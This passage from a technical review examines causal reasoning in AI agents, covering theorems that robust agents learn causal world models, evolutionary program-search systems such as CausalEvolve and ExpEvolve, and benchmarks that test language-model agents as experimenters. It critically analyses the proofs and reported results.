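Their remedy is to let the program act during training while an expert shows what they would have done at each step. The training corrects the program towards the expert's choice, but the game continues from the program's own action. This does not work with old recordings, however many there are, because a recording cannot show what would have followed a different action in the same hidden circumstances. A program also needs some causal knowledge to apply the do-operator. For example, if somebody placed the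 prize in whichever box the program opened, the program would be right to infer the prize's location from its own choice.

### Confounding in an agent's own log

In the box game, the program acts without information that the expert had. An agent can also go wrong by acting on information that it doesn't log. Suppose an agent tests a useless compound on cell cultures. It looks at a camera image before each test and tends to give the compound to healthy-looking cultures, but it logs only the treatment and whether the culture survived. Half of the cultures are healthy, and 90% of those survive, compared with 30% of the sick ones. If the agent treats 80% of the healthy cultures and 20% of the sick ones, the logged survival rate will be 78% with the compound and 42% without it. The doctors who chose which New York children to vaccinate created the same bias.

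To exclude this, Murphy assumes that an agent's actions depend only on the recorded history and context, and that any randomness in choosing them is independent of the noise in the system. An agent can satisfy the assumption by saving the images and adjusting for the health of the cultures, or by choosing at random which cultures to treat. Randomising is safer for an agent built on a language model, because the model's stated reasons for a choice may not be the real ones. Such agents also often shorten the record of a long session to save space, and may discard the reading that prompted an action before they analyse its result. A complete log kept outside the model would preserve that reading.

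### Rival hypotheses and unanswerable questions

*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its causal hypotheses explicit. A language model proposes causal relationships, and a logic program lists the combinations of them that contain no loops, no incompatible hypotheses and no effects that precede their causes. The system also checks these combinations against any available statistical tests, ranks them by confidence and simplicity, and suggests observations that would distinguish them. The agent stores findings that might help with later tasks, along with the conditions under which they held.

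The agent scores each stored relationship by adding a weight for every claim that supports it and subtracting one for every claim against it. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the relationship holds. This calculation follows Bayes's rule if the claims are independent and the weights are right, but claims are often not independent. Three claims that each favour a relationship by 4 to 1 turn even odds into 64 to 1, although the odds should stay close to 4 to 1 if all three rest on the same data. The weights also depend on the language model's confidence in each claim, so the scores would be too extreme if that confidence were too high. In one of Wu and Lu's tests, which did not require the agent to intervene in events, its forecasts of news events were right 28.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a simpler agent.

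Knowing when to give no answer is partly a solved problem. Algorithms available since 2006 take a causal graph, including any hidden common causes, and determine whether observational data are enough to fix the size of a given effect. An agent can run one of these instead of relying on a language model's judgement, although the algorithm cannot check whether the graph itself is right. If the data are not enough, the agent should report a range, such as the 25% to 75% in the earlier example of patients who might recover, and look for an experiment that would narrow it.

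### What a robust agent must have learned

A sceptic might think that a sufficiently clever agent could cope with a changing world without any causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that it could not, under these assumptions:

- The world follows a causal graph that includes all common causes, and we know how the agent's payoff depends on its decision and on the other variables.
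- The decision does not affect any other variable that influences the payoff.
- The best decision depends on how the variables are distributed.
- The agent does well after any "local" shift, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it. It also does well under random mixtures of such shifts, and somebody tells it which shift has occurred.

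An agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero under all these shifts, the agent's decisions almost always determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the payoff. If the regret is small, the decisions determine an approximate model. This model may omit weak arrows, and its errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

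The proof finds the mixture of two shifts at which the agent changes its decision. The barometer example from the first section shows how this works. Suppose an agent decides each day whether a ship should sail. Sailing earns 1 in calm weather and loses 1 in a storm, and staying in port earns nothing. If somebody sets the pressure low, a storm has probability 0.8, so sailing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average and the ship should stay. If somebody prevents storms, sailing is worth 1. Now suppose that the pressure is set low with probability q, and storms are prevented otherwise. Sailing is then worth

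−0.6q + (1 − q) = 1 − 1.6q

so a perfect agent switches from sailing to staying at q = 0.625. An observer who does not know the probability p of a storm under low pressure can work it out from the switching point, because sailing is worth 1 − 2pq in general. Setting this to zero gives p = 1/(2q) = 0.8.

The same method shows that the needle does not cause storms. When somebody forces the needle down, the probability of a storm stays at 0.31 and sailing is worth 0.38. Mixing this shift with one that makes a storm certain gives a switching point of q = 0.72, from which the observer can recover the 0.31. Forcing the needle up gives the same switching point. An agent that mistook the needle for a cause of storms would keep the ship in port whenever somebody pushed the needle down and lose 0.38 a day on average.

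An imperfect agent's switching point gives a less precise estimate. If the agent's regret can be as large as 0.05, it may switch from sailing to staying anywhere between q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, so we can only place the probability of a storm under low pressure between 0.76 and 0.84. For larger graphs, the proof works by setting all the variables but one, finding how the remaining variable responds, and repeating this for each variable.

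Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor has to judge their risks without first trying out decisions. To do this well for a wide range of treatments, the doctor must know how each one affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

The theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* assumes that the agent is told about shifts in its environment. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, objects that real agents have to detect shifts with their own sensors. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this objection, arguing that an agent that can adapt without being told could also adapt if told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem applies to it too. This is correct, but few agents can adapt without being told. If a hidden variable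 changes in a way that affects the payoff but leaves no trace in what the agent sees, an uninformed agent can do well only by luck.

The post also calls the term "world model" misleading, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. Someone who presents the agent with enough shifts can reconstruct a causal model from its decisions, but the agent need not store or consult one. Similarly, economists can reconstruct a person's preferences from consistent bets without assuming that the person calculates utilities.

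For an agent that experiments, the most restrictive assumption was that its decision affects nothing else that matters to the payoff. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result without that assumption. The theorem still does not show how an agent could acquire the causal model. If the training data fit several causal graphs that call for different decisions after a shift, no training method can guarantee robustness.

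### Agents that can pursue many goals

A later theorem applies to agents that pursue new goals in an unchanging world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can reach any sequence of up to n subgoals with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. They prove that the agent's choices determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

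√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and n = 201, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.07 for one with δ = 0.5. The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a vial 70% of the time. An observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can press the green button and then pick up the vial at most k times in 100 attempts, or press the red button and then pick it up more than k times. A perfect agent presses red when k is well below 70 and green when k is well above it, so the observer can estimate the 70% from the value of k at which the agent switches.

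An agent that only has to bring about the right state at the next step can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

The original theorem assumed that the agent never randomises and can see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but for randomising agents δ must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the buttons by tossing a coin and achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the gripper. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models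 in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav prove a related result for agents that see only part of their environment but can start again.

Richens and colleagues point out that a world model in this sense contains less causal knowledge than an agent needs to cope with shifts. Suppose a robot knows that switching on a heater raises the temperature and the pressure in a sealed flask. It can reach any goal that involves the heater without knowing whether the temperature raises the pressure or the reverse. But if somebody fits a valve that holds the pressure constant, the robot needs to know the direction to predict whether the temperature will still rise. A scientist would usually want to know the direction too.

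Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem does not show whether an agent uses the model for planning. Good behaviour in familiar conditions is an imperfect guide to what an agent will do in new ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive theoretical limits on such predictions that hold even if a world model guides the agent.

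### Whether text is enough

Both theorems concern what a capable agent must have learned, not where it could have learned it. Many agents rely on language models, which learn mostly from text. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that such models cannot be causal and only repeat causal knowledge from their training data. For example, many texts mention that it is colder at high altitudes, so a program that learns which sentences tend to go together can answer questions about altitude and temperature without any model of the atmosphere.

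Zečević and colleagues formalize this with a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables represent causal facts about another system. They conjecture that a language model answers causal questions correctly when its training text contained correlations between such facts. In their tests, the models only repeated causal knowledge from their training text, and did so poorly, but those models are now several generations old.

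A great deal of text reports experiments, so a program can receive experimental data passively. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore does not prevent it from learning the effects of interventions by reading, just as somebody who reads the report of a randomised trial learns the effect of the treatment without treating any patients. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, claims that scaling up language models is "fundamentally limited to learning correlational structures", because interventional knowledge must be actively acquired. This claim is more convincing for systems that nobody has experimented on, such as an unstudied gene, because no text contains the results and the agent will have to run some experiments itself.

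Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed that a program can also learn how to run experiments from recordings of an expert. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, they trained a program to imitate episodes in which the expert first intervened on the variables of an unfamiliar system, then used the results to achieve a goal. When they let the program intervene on new systems, it discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in its training data. A language model trained only to predict text could also follow such a strategy after seeing a few examples in its prompt, if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

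The apparent conflict with Ortega and colleagues' argument that recorded demonstrations are not enough comes from a difference in what was recorded. In the box game, the expert's choice depended on knowledge that the recordings left out, whereas the recordings Lampinen's group used included the expert's experiments, which revealed what anyone would need to know to choose the final action. A laboratory notebook that includes the failed attempts should therefore be more useful for learning how to experiment than a published paper that presents only the successful experiment.

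The parrot argument is therefore stronger as an account of where a language model gets its causal facts than as a claim about limits on the strategies it can learn. It also applies less directly to the leading models of 2026, because their developers train them on more than text. A model that learns programming by changing code, running it and checking whether the tests pass has learned from many of its own interventions.

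### Predicting orbits without learning about forces

A program can also learn to predict a system accurately without learning its mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very well. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which, according to Newton's law, is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Its force predictions were poor, and the equations the researchers found to fit them were physically meaningless and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

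The study is good evidence that accurate prediction does not imply knowledge of the mechanism, but this is not very surprising. Kepler could predict where Mars would be from the shape of its orbit, without a law of force. He would have needed one to predict what would happen if somebody moved Mars closer to the Sun. Nothing in the training data required the transformer to answer questions of that kind, so the study does not show what a similar network would learn from records of systems that somebody had disturbed.

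In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer could learn to fit ellipses to the orbits if it predicted positions as continuous quantities and trained on slightly noisy data. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the Newtonian forces instead. A long stretch of a planet's path is enough to fit an ellipse, but a network given only the last few positions has to compute the planet's acceleration. Liu's group could choose this restriction because they already knew that a planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity, not on its earlier path.

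## Program-search agents described as causal scientists

The networks in these studies learned from orbits that others had supplied. A program-search agent produces its own data by testing its own proposals, so it looks like a better candidate for an automated scientist. In AlphaEvolve, the best-known example, the user writes an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of scored programs, shows some of the better ones to a language model, asks for a modified version, scores that too, and repeats, often thousands of times. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, it matched the best known solutions on roughly 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on them in 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) mostly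 used a variant in which each program is itself a search method. For the circle-packing problem, a program might get 100 seconds to look for good arrangements, and its score would be the sum of the radii in the best one it found.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reduced the number of programs tested. The system rejects near-copies before running them, prefers to modify high-scoring programs that have few descendants, and regularly has a language model summarise what has worked. It found a better packing of 26 circles than AlphaEvolve's after testing only 150 programs.

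### CausalEvolve

Chen and colleagues built CausalEvolve, which they released in March 2026, because they thought such searches relied too much on blind evolution and on correlations. They describe discovery as a decision problem. A structural causal model θ stays fixed and hidden throughout the search. At each step the agent chooses a program p, receives a score, and updates its beliefs about θ, usually in the form of notes. A program sets some design variables X to particular values xₚ, so its expected score is

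F(p; θ) = E[Y | do(X = xₚ)]

where E[Y | do(…)] is the average value of Y after the intervention. The agent has a limited number of tests in which to find the best program and learn about θ.

They define a "Causal AI Scientist" as an agent with a rule for choosing the next program and an operator that predicts how any program would perform in any environment. The operator serves as an explanation of a program's performance. The definition does not require the predictions to be right or to come from a causal graph, so an ordinary regression of scores on program features would qualify.

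The do-notation is accurate because the agent chooses every program it tests, which makes each test an intervention. The same is true of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, so the notation does not distinguish CausalEvolve from them. Working out which part of a program is responsible for its score is harder, and CausalEvolve approaches this in two ways.

Before the search starts, a language model names measurable features of a program's output and writes code to calculate them. For circle packing, these features include how much the radii vary and how far the large circles are from the edges. At each step, the system picks a feature and a direction, such as more variation in the radii, and shows the language model the existing programs that go furthest in that direction. It alternates between picking features at random and picking the one that has led to the best scores. Showing these examples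 encourages the language model to write programs with varied radii, but it doesn't set the feature to a value, and the next program may do something else.

During the search, a language model also reads the programs and names features of their methods, such as the optimisation technique. CausalEvolve estimates the average effect of each feature from the programs tested so far. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small samples and hidden confounders may bias these estimates, but say that the estimates only need to rank the features correctly. Confounding can change the ranking too, however. Later programs descend from better parents, so a useless routine that becomes popular late in the search will seem to raise scores.

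When CausalEvolve finds a "surprise pattern", meaning a large shift in an estimated effect, it prompts the language model for a new feature that would explain the shift. For example, random restarts might usually help but harm programs with a slow optimiser. A possible response is that the restarts and the optimiser compete for the same 100 seconds, which later programs could test. This is abduction in Peirce's sense, and Dunbar's more successful students did something similar when they set out to explain their unexpected results.

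### The first theorem

Chen and colleagues support the design with two theorems. The first supposes that there are K candidate programs and that the agent knows d features of each, which form a vector xₚ of length at most 1. The expected score is a weighted sum of the features, xₚ · w, with unknown weights w, and each test adds normal noise with variance σ². For every feature, one of the programs has the value 1 for that feature and 0 for all the others. Then

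2d(σ²/ε²) log(2K/δ)

tests are enough to find a program within 2ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. An agent that assumes no relationship between the scores of different programs cannot guarantee a program within ε of the best, with the same probability, in fewer than

(K − 1)(σ²/8ε²) log(1/(2δ))

tests.

To prove the first part, suppose the agent tests each of the d single-feature programs n times and uses the average score to estimate that feature's weight. The predicted score of any program then has a normal error with variance at most σ²/n, so the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−nε²/2σ²). The chance of such an error in at least one of the K programs is at most K times as large, and this bound equals δ when n = 2(σ²/ε²) log(2K/δ). If no prediction is wrong by more than ε, the program with the highest prediction is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the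 agent can overrate the program it picks by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε.

For the second part, suppose that program 1 has an expected score of 0 and all the others have −2ε. A reliable agent must choose program 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. If program i had a score of +2ε instead, the agent would have to choose program 1 with probability at most δ, and only tests of program i can reveal the difference. Each of these tests adds, on average, (4ε)²/2σ² = 8ε²/σ² to the logarithm of the odds between the two situations, and telling them apart this reliably takes a total of at least log(1/(2δ)). The agent must therefore test program i at least (σ²/8ε²) log(1/(2δ)) times on average, and likewise each of the other K − 2 programs that might have been best. (The step that gives log(1/(2δ)) works only for δ up to about 0.15, although the theorem allows values up to 0.25.)

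With d = 20, K = 2²⁰ (about a million programs), σ = ε and δ = 0.1, the first agent needs about 670 tests and the second at least 211,000. However, the first agent's guarantee allows an error of 2ε, twice that of the second. Reducing this error to ε quadruples the number of tests the first agent needs to about 2,700, which is still far fewer than the second needs.

The saving comes from a known linear structure that the programs share, which need not be causal. The proof uses the features only to predict scores. If every program with a good optimiser also imported a certain library, "imports the library" would work just as well as "uses the optimiser". Both agents learn by choosing programs and running them, so the theorem does not compare observation with intervention. The second agent is also unlike AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which build new programs from high-scoring old ones and so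 already rely on similar programs having similar scores.

Assuming linearity also conflicts with the rest of CausalEvolve. If effects add up, a feature that helps one program helps them all, and there are no surprise patterns to find. Letting 20 yes-or-no features interact in every possible way would require 2²⁰ weights, one for each program, which would eliminate the saving from assuming linearity.

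### The second theorem

The second theorem concerns an agent that tests programs in one environment but has to choose one for use in another. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same distribution of scores for every program in the test environment. In the other environment, the best program differs between the hypotheses, and under each hypothesis the best program beats all others by at least Δ. Then under at least one of the hypotheses, the agent's choice will fall short of the best by at least Δ/2 on average, however many tests it runs.

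The test results have the same distribution under both hypotheses, so the agent chooses each program with the same probability under both. The two best programs are different, so the agent chooses at least one of them no more than half the time. If the hypothesis that favours that program is true, the agent loses at least Δ at least half the time.

Chen and colleagues describe a public benchmark in which a misleading clue always accompanies the right answer. A model that relies on the clue scores as well as one that relies on the real cause, until someone uses them where the clue is absent. In another example, the evaluator for circle packing tolerates overlaps of up to a millionth, and an exact checker might rank the programs differently.

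The theorem is correct, but it is a general limit on identification that applies to a Causal AI Scientist as much as to any other agent. The same kind of limit makes it impossible to infer the direction of the barometer's causal arrows from weather records alone. An agent can get around the limit by running tests in a second environment or finding independent evidence for one of the hypotheses, but not by keeping better notes on the first environment.

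### Results over three runs

Chen and colleagues compared CausalEvolve with ShinkaEvolve on four tasks. They ran each system three times with the same language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Higher scores are better.

| Task | ShinkaEvolve, mean | CausalEvolve, mean | ShinkaEvolve, best run | CausalEvolve, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest determinant (Hadamard) | 0.521 | 0.568 | 0.540 | 0.576 |
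| Autocorrelation inequality | 0.737 | 0.793 | 0.751 | 0.809 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.479 | 2.476 | 2.500 | 2.564 |
| Mathematics competition (AIME) | 34.4% | 38.9% | 36.7% | 40.0% |

CausalEvolve had the higher mean on three of the tasks. On circle packing, its mean was lower at all four stages of the search that the paper reports, although its best run was better. The gap on the competition was 1.3 questions out of 30. With only three runs and no measure of their spread, it is hard to tell how much of any difference is luck.

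Versions with only part of the system did nearly as well on some tasks. With only the output features and ShinkaEvolve's summaries, the mean for the determinant was 0.567. With only the method features, the system reached 0.783 on the autocorrelation inequality and the same 38.9% on the competition. None of these comparisons isolates causal reasoning, which would require a version that gave the language model the features good programs tend to have, without presenting this as an effect or looking for surprises.

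Both systems also fell well short of the best known results. No run in this comparison found circles whose radii add up to more than 2.57, although AlphaEvolve had reached 2.63586 and Lange and colleagues had beaten that. The determinants were less than two thirds of the largest known. ShinkaEvolve normally chooses between several language models, so restricting it to one may have put it at a disadvantage.

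The competition scores have the weakness that the second theorem describes. The table reports scores on the same 2024 questions that the search used to select programs. Lange and colleagues also tried their evolved program on the 2023 and 2025 questions. It improved the scores in both years, more in 2025.

### What counts as a mechanism in circle packing

It is not clear what the hidden causal model would be in a task like circle packing. The evaluator is a short piece of known code, and once a program has placed its circles, arithmetic determines the score. Much the same is true of the output features. Two of them are the density, which is the share of the square that the circles cover, and the sum of the products of every pair of radii. In a square with sides of length 1,

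(sum of radii)² = density/π + 2 × (sum of pair products)

These features are therefore components of the score, not causes of it, just as HDL and LDL are components of total cholesterol. In the determinant task, one feature is the logarithm of the determinant, which is the score on a different scale.

Features of methods are more plausible causes. ShinkaEvolve's best program for this task starts by placing the circles in a spiral, then alternates between two kinds of optimisation. An experimenter could test whether the spiral helps, but the result would not explain why one arrangement of 26 circles is better than another.

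Mathematicians have learned more by studying what the programs find. Georgiev and colleagues report that evolved search methods are hard to interpret, but that the constructions they produce can be analysed, and two of AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired further papers. They also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that solve a problem at every size, and scored these on a range of sizes. This produced a general construction for one version of the Kakeya problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction. The AI system Deep Think then proved that the construction works and found a formula for its size, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. The proof is the closest thing to a mechanism here, and obtaining it did not require estimating the effect of a routine.

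The causal description fits AlphaEvolve's engineering work better. Google DeepMind reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That figure depends on machines and workloads that nobody fully knows and that may change, so it makes sense to ask what produces the gain and whether it will last.

### ExpEvolve

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the same group with two new members, describes a revised system that replaces factors with "ideas". An idea is a readable feature of a program that takes a yes-or-no value or one of a few categories, such as the kind of starting arrangement. Programs with very different code can share an idea. The paper calls a set of ideas faithful if a program's expected score depends only on its ideas. This property resembles causal abstraction, restricted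 to average scores, and is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery.

The formula E[Y | do(X = x)] remains, but Chen and colleagues now say that "neither the analysis nor the method requires recovering the causal graph". The definition of a Causal AI Scientist and the theorem about a second environment are now in an appendix. The theorem about saving tests has the same proof, but it is now presented as a comparison between agents that reuse experience and agents that do not, which describes it better.

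The size of that saving depends on whether ideas interact. If they can interact freely, d is the number of possible combinations of ideas. ExpEvolve stops looking for new ideas once it has 12, and 12 yes-or-no ideas have 4,096 combinations. With the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives about 138,000 tests, compared with 670 for 20 features whose effects add up.

A new theorem deals with searches that stop varying their ideas. Suppose the score depends on idea A under one hypothesis, and on idea B in the same way under another. The two hypotheses favour different programs, each by a margin of at least Δ. If the agent only tests programs in which A and B have the same value, its final choice will fall short by at least Δ/2 on average under at least one hypothesis. The earlier proof still works because both hypotheses predict the same score for every program the agent tests.

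For example, suppose that all the good packing programs start from a hexagonal grid and finish with a routine that enlarges the circles, while all the bad ones do neither. Testing more programs of these two kinds will never show which step matters, but testing a program with the grid and without the routine could. This makes the new theorem a better argument for causal thinking than either of the old ones. Program searches tend to settle on variants of their best programs, and an agent that recognises the problem can solve it in the same environment by running an experiment that separates the two steps.

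ExpEvolve therefore reserves at least 40% or 60% of its tests, depending on the set-up, for programs that the language model writes without instructions about a particular idea. To find new ideas, it picks pairs of programs that its current ideas rank in the wrong order and asks a language model what distinguishes them. It then gives instructions such as "use this idea" or "avoid it", and favours the instructions that lead to high scores. When the best score stops improving, it tells the language model to try something other than what the top programs have in common.

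ExpEvolve credits each instruction by comparing the resulting program with uninstructed programs from the same generation, which removes the advantage of ideas that become popular late. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the idea, because instructed prompts also include the best program so far, while the others normally include three earlier programs chosen at random. ExpEvolve decides which ideas are worth trying by comparing the average scores of programs with and without them. Chen and colleagues state that this difference is only an association, but the language model's prompt labels it an "ATE", the usual abbreviation for average treatment effect.

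ExpEvolve has the language model write a new program, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an edit meant to change one idea may also change others. Running a program with and without a single component would be a much cleaner test.

ExpEvolve was tested on 11 mathematical tasks, with three runs of 200 programs for each and two ways of dividing the programs into generations. The main baseline, SCS, shows the language model three random earlier programs. ExpEvolve's mean final result was better than SCS's in 19 of the 22 comparisons and equal in the other three. Its best circle packing, at 2.63598, was slightly better than AlphaEvolve's. It also improved another agent's mean results on all six machine-learning tasks tested. This is considerably stronger evidence than the results on four tasks in the CausalEvolve paper.

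It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to the ideas. According to the paper's summary, ExpEvolve needs up to five times fewer tests. A more detailed comparison on four tasks measured how soon ExpEvolve matched the final mean of SCS, and found reductions of between 1.7 and 26.2 times. But in the three cases with the largest reductions, ExpEvolve matched that mean after 5, 10 and 13 programs, before it had started looking for ideas, which it does only once it has 15 working programs. In the other five cases, the reductions were between 1.7 and 6.3 times.

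Chen and colleagues also describe one run of 200 programs in detail. Eleven programs set a new record, and six of those came from instructions about ideas. Those instructions produced 92 of the 200 programs, so one would expect about five of the records to come from them even if they made no difference. But the prompts for the other programs also listed the most promising ideas, so the ideas may have helped with the other five records too.

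## Tests of language-model agents as experimenters

To test whether agents understand the systems they experiment on, several groups have built artificial systems whose causal model they know and the agent does not. They can check the agent's account of the mechanism as well as its success at the practical task, and work out what it could have learned from its experiments. In most program-search tasks, nobody can say what mechanism the agent should have found, so a high score does not show whether it understood anything.

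### Predicting a frequency without the full graph

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated laboratory with two crystals. A randomly generated structural causal model connects properties such as temperature, pressure and conductivity to the frequency at which a crystal resonates. The agent receives some records of earlier measurements. It then uses shift interventions to adjust the first crystal's properties one at a time, and sees how the other properties and the frequency respond. It must predict the frequency of the second crystal, whose other properties it can see, and write down the causal graph and the equation for the frequency.

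The score for the graph combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the agent lists. The combined score is

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is 1 only for a perfect graph. The table gives averages for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, on 50 systems with six variables.

| Records | Interventions | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
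|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 5 | 74% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 20 | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The model predicted best when it could only observe, but recovered the graph much better when it could also intervene. Yang and colleagues conclude that a correct prediction is not enough to show that an agent has recovered the mechanism. They are right, but the score of 0.47 reflects a graph that was incomplete rather than false. With 20 records and no interventions, every arrow the model listed was correct, and it found all the arrows into the frequency. It left out the arrows between the other properties, which it did not need for its prediction.

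For example, suppose that frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity. The standard version of the task has no noise in this equation, so three suitable records are enough to solve for the constant and the two coefficients. Those records do not show whether temperature affects conductivity or the reverse. The direction doesn't matter for predicting the frequency of a crystal whose temperature and conductivity are both visible, but it would matter for predicting the effect of heating the crystal. The fall in accuracy from 92% to 80% is a difference of six systems out of 50, each run once, so some of it may be chance.

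The smaller GPT-5-mini sometimes failed in the opposite way, finding most of the causes but not the form of their effects. When Yang and colleagues kept the same four-variable graphs but made the equations quadratic, its accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, while its score for the graph fell only from 0.79 to 0.74.

### Repairing a cell without finding the fault

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, found that some agents repaired a simulated organism but gave a wrong account of its mechanism. Each organism has 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. It also has one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is permanently on. The agent cannot see how the genes influence one another. It has 31 experiments in which to block genes, raise or lower their activity, switch on signals, and observe the traits.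 It must name the fault before it tests any repair, so it cannot find a repair by trial and error and then invent a diagnosis to match.

A diagnosis earns full marks for identifying both the right component and the right kind of fault, and half marks for the right component alone. The repair score is the share of abnormal traits that return to their healthy range. The table gives the results for 20 organisms of medium difficulty.

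| Agent | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

A simplified example shows how an agent can repair an organism without diagnosing it. Suppose that gene A activates gene B, which raises a trait:

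A → B → trait

The trait is too high because one of the two genes is stuck at high activity, and blocking a gene works even if it is stuck.

| Experiment | If A is stuck | If B is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Block B | trait falls | trait falls |
| Block A | trait falls | trait stays high |

Blocking B repairs the organism in both cases, so its success is no evidence about which gene is at fault. Blocking A can distinguish between the two cases.

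Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible fault under every available experiment. They found that only seven of the 60 organisms had a rival fault that no available experiment could distinguish from the true one. In 91% of the sessions where at least one rival could be ruled out, the agent ran an experiment that separated the true fault from a rival, usually many experiments before its diagnosis. But the diagnosis was correct in only 30% of the sessions where the agent had run such an experiment.

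In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, still diagnosed a fault in G008, and then repaired the organism.

The 91% figure probably makes the agents look worse than they were. A result that rules out one rival may leave others, and in 15 of the organisms no single experiment rules out all of them. More importantly, the calculation uses the true network, which the agents had to work out. In 14 organisms, only the true fault fits the initial symptoms, so anyone who knew the network could identify the fault without an experiment. The agents diagnosed only 31% of these. Gogleva and colleagues also wrote a program that blocked and boosted every gene in turn. It was given the general form of the equations but scored only 10% on diagnosis, so it is unclear how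 well an ideal reasoner could do with 31 experiments.

### Drones, storms and survivors

Unlike those two tests, CausalGame deliberately supplies misleading data. Chen and colleagues built selection bias, measurement error and hidden confounders into its 14 scenarios. The agent designs a drone by choosing how well to protect each part. It can try out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but it sees damage only on those that return. It then submits one design, which the game tests on a fleet of 1,000.

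In one group of scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Surviving drones therefore tend to have broken antennas, and an agent may conclude that antennas need more protection. The best design leaves the antenna unprotected so that storms destroy it.

Another group imitates a mistake about cholera. William Farr, a contemporary of John Snow, noticed that the disease was rarer in the higher parts of London, where the water was also cleaner. In the game, drones that fly low are often lost, but the reason is electromagnetic interference, which is stronger in the zones where drones fly low and which the agent cannot see at first. The rules are

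effective interference = interference × (1 − 0.015 × shield − filter)

probability of failure = 1.5 × (effective interference − 0.1)

where the probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, and installing a signal filter contributes 0.55. If the interference is 0.8, an unprotected drone is certain to fail. With a shield of 25 and the filter, the effective interference is 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06, which is too low to cause any failures. Improving the engine so that the drone can fly higher misses the real cause.

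Chen and colleagues tested 30 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 52% for designs chosen at random and theoretical optima of 78% to 85%. The agents also wrote reports explaining their designs, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning.

The 68% average combines very different results. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 79% in the six antenna scenarios, close to the stated optimum of about 82%, and 70% in six of the interference scenarios. It scored 31% and 27% in the remaining two because conditions change between the trial flights and the final test. In one of these, storms occur on 70% of trial flights but only 30% of final flights, so a design that works only in storms will look good and then fail. An agent cannot learn from its trial flights that the weather will change, so these two scores are poor evidence about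 its causal reasoning. The average over the other twelve scenarios is 74%. The stated optima also need correcting, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 93% in one antenna scenario.

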